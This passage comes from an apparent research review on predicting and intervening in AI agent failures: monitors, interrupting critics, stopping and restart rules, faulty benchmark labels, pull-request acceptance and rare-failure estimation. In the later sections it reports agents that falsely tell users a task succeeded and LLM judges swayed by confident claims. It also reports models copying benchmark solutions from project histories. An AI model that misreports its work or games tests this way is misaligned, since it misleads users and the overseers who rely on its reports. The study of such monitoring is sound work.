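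With the threshold set to stop about 5% of successful runs, this monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents, while a rule based only on the number of steps saved 10.0% to 12.0%. On the agent that supplied the training data, the monitor caught 30.5% of failures and the step rule caught 19.8%, so the monitor uses more than the length of the run. Some of its advantage may still come from task difficulty, because a version without the agent's recent steps caught 22.8%.

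*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tested monitors of a similar design on SWE-bench Verified, using seven recent models that had each attempted every task once. Assunção also co-wrote the main study. Among the runs still going at step 20, the monitors had a pooled AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63. Predicting failure from the share of 16 other models that failed the same task gave an AUROC of 0.92.

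Shi and Assunção had only one run per model, so they could only compare different models on the same task. The monitors scored about 0.60 on these comparisons, but mostly by detecting weaker models. They ranked the two runs correctly 68% to 69% of the time when the generally weaker model had failed, but only 42% of the time when it had succeeded and the stronger model had failed. Adding the monitors' scores to predictions based on task difficulty and model identity did not measurably improve them.

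These monitors lacked the problem statement, the same-task training pairs and the test estimates that Wang and colleagues used, so their failure doesn't show whether the original monitor can tell failed runs from successful runs of the same task. Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on five runs of each of 100 tasks. Comparing failed runs only with successful runs of the same task in those data would answer this directly.

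## Acting on a predicted failure

A correct warning is useful only if the response to it makes the run more likely to succeed, or at least cheaper. Google's warnings about risky files had no measurable effect on reviewers. Agents do react to warnings, but sometimes by abandoning a correct answer.

### A critic that interrupts

In a February 2026 experiment, researchers trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent's run will fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on held-out tasks. Wang et al. and Esfandyaridoulabi et al. both cite the experiment as evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee useful intervention.

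The critic checked agents as they worked. When its estimate of the risk passed a threshold, the software either undid the agent's last action, so that the agent had to choose again, or added a message that the action might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider.

The researchers tried this with three models on HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (research tasks for an assistant) and ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation). They tested both interventions with and without rescaling the critic's probabilities. The table shows the best setting in each case.

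| Benchmark | Model | Success without critic | Success with critic | Change (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | −26.0 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
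| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |

The samples were small: 100 tasks from HotPotQA, 30 from GAIA and 202 from ALFWorld, with three runs each. The researchers estimated that they could reliably detect changes of about 5, 12 and 4 points, respectively. Only MiniMax's losses exceed these thresholds. The gain of 2.8 points had a p-value of 0.014, but it was the best of six settings, so it is weak evidence that the critic helped.

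On HotPotQA, every run that the critic spoiled would otherwise have succeeded within the agent's first two steps. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo", but after three interruptions it returned Chinese characters instead. On another question, it had the right answer at once but kept searching and being interrupted until it ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

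Better timing would not have prevented most of the harm. On HotPotQA, Qwen solved 51% of tasks when the critic timed the interruptions and 49% when they were equally frequent but randomly timed. Interruptions also harmed some models more than others. Before rescaling, the critic interrupted GLM about as often as MiniMax (2.5 and 2.8 times per task), yet GLM's success rate on HotPotQA did not fall when the software undid its actions.

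With a perfect critic, the software would have intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, and success on HotPotQA would have risen by just 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running every task twice and always picking the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, though this requires a perfect way of choosing between finished answers.

### When interruption helps

The researchers explain these results with three numbers:

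- *p*, the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention
- *r*, the recovery rate, or the share of those failures that become successes with intervention
- *d*, the disruption rate, or the share of successes that become failures.

Intervention gains *p* × *r* of all tasks and loses (1 − *p*) × *d*, so

change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

This is positive when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

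If recovery and disruption are equally likely, intervention is worthwhile only when the agent fails more than half of its tasks. This helps explain why the only gains came on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed.

The researchers recommend measuring these rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks, with and without the critic. In their ALFWorld pilot, *p* was 0.89, *r* was 0.12 and *d* was 0.56. The threshold was therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or 0.82, which is below the actual failure rate. The expected gain was

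0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 points.

A pilot this small gives a poor estimate of the disruption rate *d*, because few runs succeed. If the agent attempts each of 50 tasks once, the estimate depends on only five or six successes. If *d* were 0.8 instead of 0.56, the expected gain would fall to 1.9 points. On the full benchmark, the setting recommended for pilots (undoing actions, with rescaled probabilities) raised success by only 1.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for GLM.

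The formula is true by definition on the tasks used to measure the three rates, so there it is not a prediction and gives the same answer as comparing success with and without the critic. Runs also vary by chance, so some failures would become successes, and some successes failures, even without a critic. This inflates both *r* and *d*, although the effects cancel out on average in the overall change.

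The formula can predict results on other tasks only if *r* and *d* stay the same, and they may not. GLM's published rates for HotPotQA and GAIA combined are 0.25 for recovery and 0.15 for disruption. With GLM's 66% failure rate on GAIA, the formula predicts a gain of about 11 percentage points, but GLM's success rate on GAIA fell in every setting. A pilot should therefore use the same model, intervention and kind of task as the planned deployment.

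### Stopping a run for good

If nobody retries a stopped run, it cannot recover, so *r* is zero and the success rate can only fall. The benefit is the money saved, which must exceed the cost of running the monitor by enough to make up for the stopped runs that would have succeeded.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, express this as cost per solved task. Let *g* be the share of the agents' cost that stopping saves, *m* the monitor's cost as a share of the same total, and *l* the share of successful runs that it stops. Compared with finishing every run, the cost per solved task is multiplied by

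(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *l*),

so stopping pays when *g* > *m* + *l*.

Liang and colleagues' monitor is a set of five fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model. At step 5 and every third step after that, each copy reads the agent's last three actions and their results and estimates the risk of failure. The monitor stops the run if the average estimate passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a separate sample. They trained the monitor on runs by GPT models, tested it by replaying complete runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared it with letting every run finish.

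| Benchmark | Agent's model | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the monitor greatly reduces both spending and the number of solved tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded and 30 of the 69 that would have failed. Total spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%.

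The threshold, set on tasks from SWE-rebench, did not transfer well. It stopped 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, although the monitor ranked runs almost equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs on Pro give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. In Bangash and colleagues' tests of defect predictors, F1 scores, which also depend on a threshold, likewise varied even though the ranking stayed steady.

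A monitor's cost matters as much as its accuracy. The 425 GPT-5.6 Luna runs on SWE-bench Verified cost $28.44 in total. The small monitor's checks cost $0.44, while using the larger GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge cost $33.20. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate judge of Claude Sonnet's runs, and its stops saved 16.0% of the agent's cost on SWE-bench Verified, but its checks cost 44.9% of the same total, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

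An agent can also forecast its own failure without a separate monitor. *BAGEN* (2026) tests stopping a run when the agent's model predicts that the agent can't finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues' monitor also stops some runs that would have succeeded. At the 5% setting, it saved 20.4% of tokens across 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, stopping about 51 failing runs and 16 successful ones. Losing those 16 would lower the success rate from 66.6% to 63.4%, but tokens per solved task would still fall by about 16%.

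These savings are consistent with the budget replay by Esfandyaridoulabi et al., which compared stopping runs with choosing easier tasks. Liang et al. and Wang et al. compare stopping with finishing one run of every task, so a monitor can save money just by recognising hard tasks.

### Restarting with the earlier edits

A restart gives the agent another chance, but it also replaces some runs that would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues tried to limit this loss by keeping the agent's work. Their restart works as follows:

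1. After an alarm, wait for the agent's next edit to the code and then for five steps without another. If no edit follows, use the most recent one.
2. Save the edits and start a new run with the same model, the original code and none of the earlier conversation.
3. Offer the saved edits as an optional addition that the agent can inspect, apply or remove.
4. Tell the agent that the edits may be correct, incomplete or wrong, and that it should reproduce the problem before trying them.

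They compared this with a cold restart, which starts over without anything from the first attempt. They used a looser threshold for both, one that stops about 25% of successful runs, because the 5% setting catches too few failures to make restarts useful. The counts in the table follow from their published percentages for 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B.

| | No monitor | Cold restart | Restart with edits |
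|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recovered, of 114 failing runs stopped | | 23 | 33 |
| Lost, of 80 successful runs stopped | | 22 | 7 |
| Success rate | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The alarms were the same in both cases, so better prediction can't explain the difference. Most of the difference came from the successful runs. An agent whose work was nearly right could continue from its edits and finish, whereas a cold restart discarded them.

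Given the recovery and disruption rates, the monitor helps with a cold restart only if the agent fails more than about 32% of tasks, and it failed 33.4%. If the edits are available, the threshold drops to about 10%.

The gain of 5.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.6. Two other models gained 3.0 to 4.0 points, but neither model's advantage over a cold restart was statistically significant on its own. Restarting with the edits also used more tokens than a cold restart, so the two weren't compared on an equal token budget. The monitors for this test required 11 runs of each training task by the model being monitored, which is a lot of computation for a model that a company may soon replace.

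Wang and colleagues also tested SWE-PRM, a method in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, gives the agent written feedback as it works. The success rate rose by 4.2 points for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 3.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B. They conclude that such feedback disrupts strong agents, which would fit the formula because a strong agent has more successes to lose. However, neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.050 and 0.060).

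The restarts probably also benefited from late alarms. The critic did its harm on HotPotQA in the first two steps, whereas Wang and colleagues' monitor raises no alarm before step 20. Waiting that long would not suit every task, because many HotPotQA runs end almost immediately.

### Hard tasks, weak models and bad runs

Shi and Assunção distinguish three reasons why a run may fail, each of which calls for a different response:

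| Cause | What would happen in other runs | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Most models fail it too | Stop or ask a human |
| Weak model | The model fails many tasks that others solve | Switch to a stronger model |
| Bad run | The same model often solves the task | Retry |

A failure score alone isn't enough to choose between these responses. Suppose a monitor accurately gives two runs an 80% risk of failure each. In one, the agent is working normally on a task that it solves only 20% of the time. In the other, the agent solves its task 90% of the time but has started to rewrite the wrong file in this run. A retry would have a 20% chance of success in the first case, no better than continuing, and a 90% chance in the second.

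A monitor that mostly detects difficulty will tend to choose the wrong runs to retry. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with an imaginary agent that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If it attempts 50 of each, it fails 45 hard tasks and 5 easy ones. A monitor based on difficulty would flag the 45 hard tasks, and retrying them would solve 4.5 on average. Retrying the 5 easy tasks would also solve 4.5 on average, with a ninth as many retries.

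*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about education. Midterm grades may predict dropout well, but a student who needs tutoring in the prerequisites may have the same grades as one who works too many hours and needs financial aid. A calculus test or a question about working hours predicts dropout less well but is a better guide to what would help. In their mathematical model, predicting the outcome is the best guide to action only if a single action is decisive.

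Bad runs seem to be common. Shi and Assunção analysed repeated runs by two older Llama models on 522 tasks. Differences in task difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same task by the same model accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited to particular tasks. Retrying could therefore fix many failures, but the monitors they tested could not identify them. Between 64% and 82% of the variation in the monitors' scores was between tasks.

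Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they restarted runs that their monitor had stopped. A cold restart succeeded about 20% of the time if the original run would have failed, compared with 72% if it would have succeeded. Most of the failures the monitor caught were therefore probably on tasks that were hard for the model.

Switching models is less promising than it looks. On SWE-bench Verified, the best of the seven models Shi and Assunção studied solved 76.8% of tasks, while 86.8% of tasks were solved by at least one of the seven. Chance alone could explain this 10-point gap, since it produced gaps as large in simulations where no model was specially suited to any task. For example, if one model has a 70% chance of solving each task and another has a 60% chance, at least one of them succeeds 88% of the time, although the first is always the better choice. Running the first model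 twice would do better, at 91%.

When Shi and Assunção trained a program to choose a model for each new task, it gained only 0.41 points over always using the best model, with a confidence interval from −1.83 to 2.85. Passing every failure to a fixed second model gained 6.91 points, but this gain comes from making a second attempt and assumes that someone detects every failure correctly. Their program used only simple features of the task description, so a better one might gain more. But no choice among the seven models could have prevented the 45% of failures on tasks that none of them solved.

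### Warnings that name a problem

Some monitors look for particular mistakes instead of predicting the final outcome. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta tested on its developers' coding agents. The monitor runs alongside the agent and looks for four problems: ignored instructions, changes nobody asked for, repetitive loops and failed use of tools. When it finds one, it adds specific guidance to the agent's conversation. For example, after one agent's test command failed, the monitor told the agent to run a setup script first.

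Meta switched this on for half of its traffic for 15 days. The tool-call failure rate fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. The effects are small, but they come from a controlled trial with real users, unlike Google's before-and-after comparison or the replays.

Nanda and colleagues also report that agents recovered from 91% of problems when the monitor intervened once. A language model judged recovery from the next 15 steps, and there was no comparison group for this measure. Agents sometimes recovered before the guidance arrived, and the 91% includes those recoveries. In a separate comparison, checks found a problem 15.1% of the time when the agent received guidance and 18.6% when it did not, which suggests a much smaller benefit.

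A more detailed warning isn't always better. In the critic experiment, the researchers replaced the standard message with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without interruption, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The problems that Meta's monitor looks for are easier to act on because many, such as a command repeated three times, are visible in the run itself. A wrong solution to the user's problem may not be visible there, and Nanda and colleagues report no measure of whether the agents' finished code was correct.

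## Test errors, rejected pull requests and false reports of success

The labels that mark agents' runs as successes or failures can be wrong, as labels in defect data often are. Some tests reject correct code, maintainers turn down working changes for unrelated reasons, and agents report success when they have failed.

### Tests that reject correct code

Much of the evidence on predicting agent failure comes from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created this benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older set and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because some tests reject correct solutions and models have seen some of the tasks in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

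The 138 tasks that OpenAI audited were those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The serious faults they found in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, were of several kinds:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demand a detail that the description doesn't mention. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.
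- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that nobody asked for. One description reports a missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other problems that the developers fixed in the same change.
- The remaining 5.1% have various other faults.

A model that failed these 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Strong models pass some of the faulty tasks, so they must also fail some sound ones, but many of their recorded failures may come from faults in the tests.

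These mistakes in the labels are systematic, because the same tests reject the same correct solutions from every agent. Random mistakes would make failures harder to predict, but these make the task look reliably hard, so a predictor gets a better score by predicting failure on it. This may partly explain why Ge and colleagues' predictions improved when their language model could also read the tests. A benchmark designer could use such a prediction, but a user wants to know whether the agent's code will work.

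Faulty tests cause a different problem for a monitor that watches runs. Suppose two runs add type hints to the diagram tool equally well, but only one happens to name its function `get_annotation`, the name the tests require. That run counts as a success and the other as a failure, so the monitor has to learn a difference unrelated to quality.

### Answers that models have already seen

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1.

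OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. Each model could reproduce the correct change or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI gives examples but no overall rate. StarCoder's training data is public, and *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in it. On another benchmark, StarCoder scored 4.9 times higher on problems that had leaked into its training data than on the rest, although the leaked problems may have been easier.

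Contamination adds successes that an agent would not repeat on unfamiliar code. A predictor trained on these results will overestimate the agent's success on a company's private code, which was probably not in the model's training data. Contamination can also change which tasks are hard for a particular model, so results from a model that has memorised a solution are a poor guide to the results of one that has not. A model that has memorised the original change can also pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions.

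OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing that benchmark too. An automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* classifies 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, based on an independent check of the whole set.

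Some tests in SWE-bench Pro accept incomplete fixes, so the labels contain false successes as well as false failures. Agents can also find the answers without having memorised them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A monitor trained on such runs could learn to treat searching the history as a sign of good work.

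### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI models and 47 of the original human changes. The maintainers did not know who had written each change.

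The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had been merged into the projects. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. The models date from 2024 and 2025. They had one attempt each and could not respond to comments as a human developer would.

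METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid changes. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found valid ones on only one task. This is far below the rate in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model often failed. Maintainers may also reject working code for its style, which would lower METR's rate. With only 27 tasks, the true rate could be nearly 20%.

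A predictor trained on test results may therefore predict poorly what a maintainer will accept. Training it on maintainers' decisions would solve this problem, but those decisions are inconsistent too.

### Predicting acceptance

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. Maintainers review it, may ask for revisions, and then merge or close it. Most research on agents' pull requests uses a collection called AIDev. Dautovi and Wu (2026) report in *VeeReview* that it contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents in 116,211 repositories. Researchers usually study a subset of 33,596 from more popular projects, along with 6,618 pull requests by humans. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that the data don't distinguish agents that acted on their own from agents that a developer had instructed.

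Even the merge rate depends on whether pull requests that are still open count as failures. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) counts them as not merged and reports that maintainers merged 43% of the pull requests from GitHub Copilot. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excludes them and reports 55%.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict the outcome at the moment someone opens a pull request. They carefully excluded everything that happens later, such as reviewers' comments and test results. Their inputs fall into four groups:

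- the length and structure of the title and description
- the project's popularity and programming language, and the time of submission
- the size and spread of the change, such as lines added and files touched
- a rough label for its purpose, such as a fix or a new feature, based on keywords.

The table compares some of their predictors.

| Predictor | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.676 |
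| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 0.617 |
| Always predict a merge | 0.957 | 0.500 |

Pansuriya and colleagues predicted pull request acceptance with a modest AUROC of 0.676. They conclude that acceptance prediction is feasible, partly because F1 exceeds 0.95. But maintainers had merged 92% of the pull requests in these data, so AUROC is a better measure than F1, which would be almost as high if every prediction were a merge.

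It may also overstate how well the predictor would work on a new project. The researchers split the data into five parts at random, not by repository or date, so the predictor may have recognised repositories from its training data. The same may have happened with the repository measurements for coding tasks.

It is unclear whether the signals hold for both human and agent authors. When Pansuriya and colleagues used equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, the random forest's AUROC fell to 0.609. They report similar prediction errors for the two groups, but they did not train a predictor on one group and test it on the other.

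*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the same signal can point in opposite directions for human and agent pull requests. Each extra reviewer comment went with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for humans and 2.8% lower odds for agents. Signals also varied between agents, as each additional commit (a saved set of edits) went with roughly double the odds of a merge for Copilot but about 7% lower odds for Devin.

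Yoshioka and colleagues' predictors had much higher AUROCs, 0.960 for agents and 0.878 for humans, because they used information from after submission. One input was whether the person who submitted the change also merged it, which multiplied the odds of a merge for agents by 5,419 but isn't known when the request arrives. Using it was reasonable because the study aimed to explain outcomes, but the scores are not evidence that early prediction works. Pansuriya and colleagues cite an earlier study of human pull requests in which the AUROC dropped from 0.94 to 0.77 without the inputs that change after submission.

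The closest work that does split its data by repository and time predicts how much reviewing a change will need. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of agents' pull requests will be among the 20% with the most reviews and comments.

| Inputs | AUROC, later pull requests | AUROC, new repositories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Size of the change only | 0.933 | 0.65 |
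| All inputs available at submission | 0.957 | 0.835 |

Size alone was almost enough for prediction when the test data came later but could include repositories from the training data. In new repositories, size predicted poorly, and the other inputs, such as file types, helped a lot. This resembles the defect research, where simple size rules often did well and applying models to new projects was difficult.

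Dao and colleagues also report an AUROC above 0.95 when they left one agent out of training and tested on it. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.835 for new repositories, because the two tests should be about equally hard. In a sample that Dautovi and Wu drew from AIDev, only 62 of 958 repositories had pull requests from more than one agent, so leaving out an agent should also remove most of its repositories from training.

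### Why maintainers reject agents' changes

Rejection often has little to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests by agents. In 38% of them, no human had meaningfully reviewed the change, and another 23% duplicated existing work. Failed builds or tests accounted for 17%, and reviewers called the code incorrect in only 3%.

Nakashima and colleagues examined 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from humans. In 68% of cases nobody gave a reason. The share for humans was 62%, so this is not specific to agents. Other rejections reflect how people use a particular agent. Devin automatically closes its own inactive pull requests, and inactivity explained 32% of its rejections. Some developers were only trying out an agent and never meant to merge its work.

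For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests by agents, both merged and rejected, each with at least one human comment. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failed tests or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for a workflow reason, such as a duplicate or a long period of inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation.

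Of the 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% needed a reviewer's help. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer edited the code directly. An agent's original submission can therefore be incomplete even when the pull request is labeled "merged".

These differences affect comparisons between agents. The table combines the rejection rates in Peralta and colleagues' full data with the reasons for rejection in their sample. The third column is an estimate because it assumes that each agent's sampled rejections are typical of all its rejections.

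| Agent | Rejected | Rejected with a clear agent failure | Merged changes that needed help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 29% | 14% | 1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 41% | 14% | 59% |
| Devin | 46% | 11% | 23% |

Devin's pull requests are rejected much more often than Codex's, but a slightly smaller share of them are clear failures, though unexplained rejections could reverse that second comparison. A predictor trained on merge outcomes would rate Devin's changes as risky, even though much of the difference in rejection rates may come from automatic closures and the habits of the projects that use Devin. Its predictions would still help a maintainer who wants to know which requests will be merged, but they would be much less useful for judging whether the code is correct.

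Better labels would require judging the work itself, which is difficult even for people. Dautovi and Wu used a language model and a set of rules to judge whether each pull request contained evidence that someone had checked the change. The results matched human labels in 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, below the 80% minimum they had set. But the two human raters hardly agreed with each other either, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch came from the model's errors.

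### Agents that wrongly report success

Agents that use tools, such as a booking system, often finish by telling the user what they have done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies cases where the agent reports success but the system's records show failure. For example, an airline's AI agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

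Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight recent models on tau2-bench, the test of customer-service agents. False reports of success made up 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telephone company tasks. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the device, which may make false reports harder to sustain. However, this is only one domain, with 15 false reports, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

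The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to produce arguments that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps, agents reported success in 76% of failed runs. This figure covers older models, such as GPT-4o, and only runs in which the agent recorded whether it had succeeded. Advani also left out scaffolds that always record success, so the AppWorld and tau2-bench rates are not directly comparable.

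The tau2-bench labels are imperfect. A run counts as a false success if it failed and the agent's last message includes a phrase such as "has been processed" and doesn't mention a problem. This might include an agent that truthfully reports one completed step but got another part of the task wrong. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. About a fifth of all failures were too ambiguous to label.

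### Language-model judges and simple detectors

Many developers ask a second language model to read a run and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with five sets of instructions. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones on tau2-bench was 0.64. Giving the judges the full specification of the correct result did not help. They tended to give higher ratings to confident language, so they rated runs where the agent wrongly claimed success as more successful than runs where it admitted failure. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better.

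Simple detectors did better. They count words and pairs of words in a run, then use logistic regression or XGBoost to estimate the chance that a reported success is false. The table gives their AUROCs on tau2-bench for different kinds of test data.

| Test data | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen runs | 0.913 | 0.940 |
| Runs by a new model | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| New tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 |
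| New domain (airline to retail, or the reverse) | 0.696 | 0.665 |

The detectors transfer well to new models, less well to new tasks and poorly to new domains, where products, names and tools differ. These AUROCs are pooled, so the detectors may score well partly by recognising hard tasks. Consistent with this, a detector that was not given the final message, where the agent makes its claim, still scored 0.924 on randomly chosen runs.

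Advani reports an even higher AUROC of 0.953 for new tasks on AppWorld, but that result is less useful. The AppWorld data contain only failed runs, and the detector separates those in which the agent recorded success from those in which it recorded failure, which anyone can read directly from the agent's record. Without successful runs, the data can't be used to test the hard part, which is telling real successes from false ones.

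The AUROC of logistic regression on tau2-bench recovers from about 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. About one in ten airline and retail runs was a false success, so a company would need to check roughly 500 to 1,000 runs against its database to find 50 to 100 of them. At the telephone company's rate, it would need to check about 13,500 runs to find 50. A company that can do these checks automatically could check every run and do without a detector. Tuning makes most sense where each check is slow or needs a person.

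A tuned detector also raises many false alarms. If it flags the most suspicious 10% of runs on tau2-bench, it catches 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of its flags are wrong. With the same recall and false alarm rate on the telephone tasks, where false successes are much rarer, only about 5% of flags would be right. Rarity lowers precision in the same way in NASA's defect data.

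### Failures by tool

If some tools cause more failures than others, the tools in a task might help predict whether it will fail. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) partly supports this, because for most models, runs with more tool errors succeeded less often.

The causes of errors differ by tool. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of agents in realistic settings, a faulty command or script caused 53% of failed command-line calls, and a missing file or folder caused 60% of failed file operations. All failed calls to messaging and similar tools were runtime errors in the tool. These percentages are shares of failed calls, so they don't measure how often each tool fails.

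The mistakes an agent makes also depend on its model. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and law, and counted four kinds of mistake: skipping a necessary tool, ignoring a tool's result, inventing a result and calling a tool unnecessarily. Models with similar total scores made different mistakes. On tasks that needed no tool, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, differed by 89 percentage points because the Llama model nearly always called one anyway. A warning about unnecessary calls would therefore be useful for the Llama model but almost useless for the Qwen model.

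A tool's response can also help predict failure early. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave agents unreliable search results and tried to predict failure from the first search alone. A logistic regression on simple features, such as the words shared by the question and the result, separated many later failures from successes in held-out data. As with other early predictions, some of this accuracy may reflect the difficulty of the question.

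Models that detect tool errors remain largely untested on new tools. *ToolCritic* (2025) describes a model that detects eight kinds of tool error in conversations and gives the agent feedback. The model learned from one fixed set of tools. It recognised some errors with other tools, but the paper doesn't claim that it generalises to them.

Even the label for a single tool call depends on the scoring rule. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counted a call as correct if the agent chose the right tool and gave it the right inputs. It also tried to estimate how badly an early mistake damages later calls and how often agents recover, but abandoned both estimates because they depended on the scoring rule rather than on what the agents had done.

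## Estimating rare failures before deployment

Before releasing a system, a developer also wants to know how often a serious failure will occur across all users, even if it never appeared in testing. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 test queries (1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰), but should occur about ten times in a million queries after release.

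Developers can catch rarer failures with larger tests, but the tests must be very large. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a developer needs a number of queries equal to about three divided by the failure rate. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries, that is about 300,000 queries. OpenAI similarly reports that 100,000 conversations in its own tests have a 95% chance of including a failure whose true rate is about 0.003%.

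### A probability for each query

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test query by estimating the chance that it triggers a failure, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A single response shows only whether the failure happened that time. Because a model's responses vary, a query that usually gets a refusal may get harmful instructions one time in 500. A developer can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many responses or, with much less compute, by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence.

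The highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective query. The forecast extends this trend:

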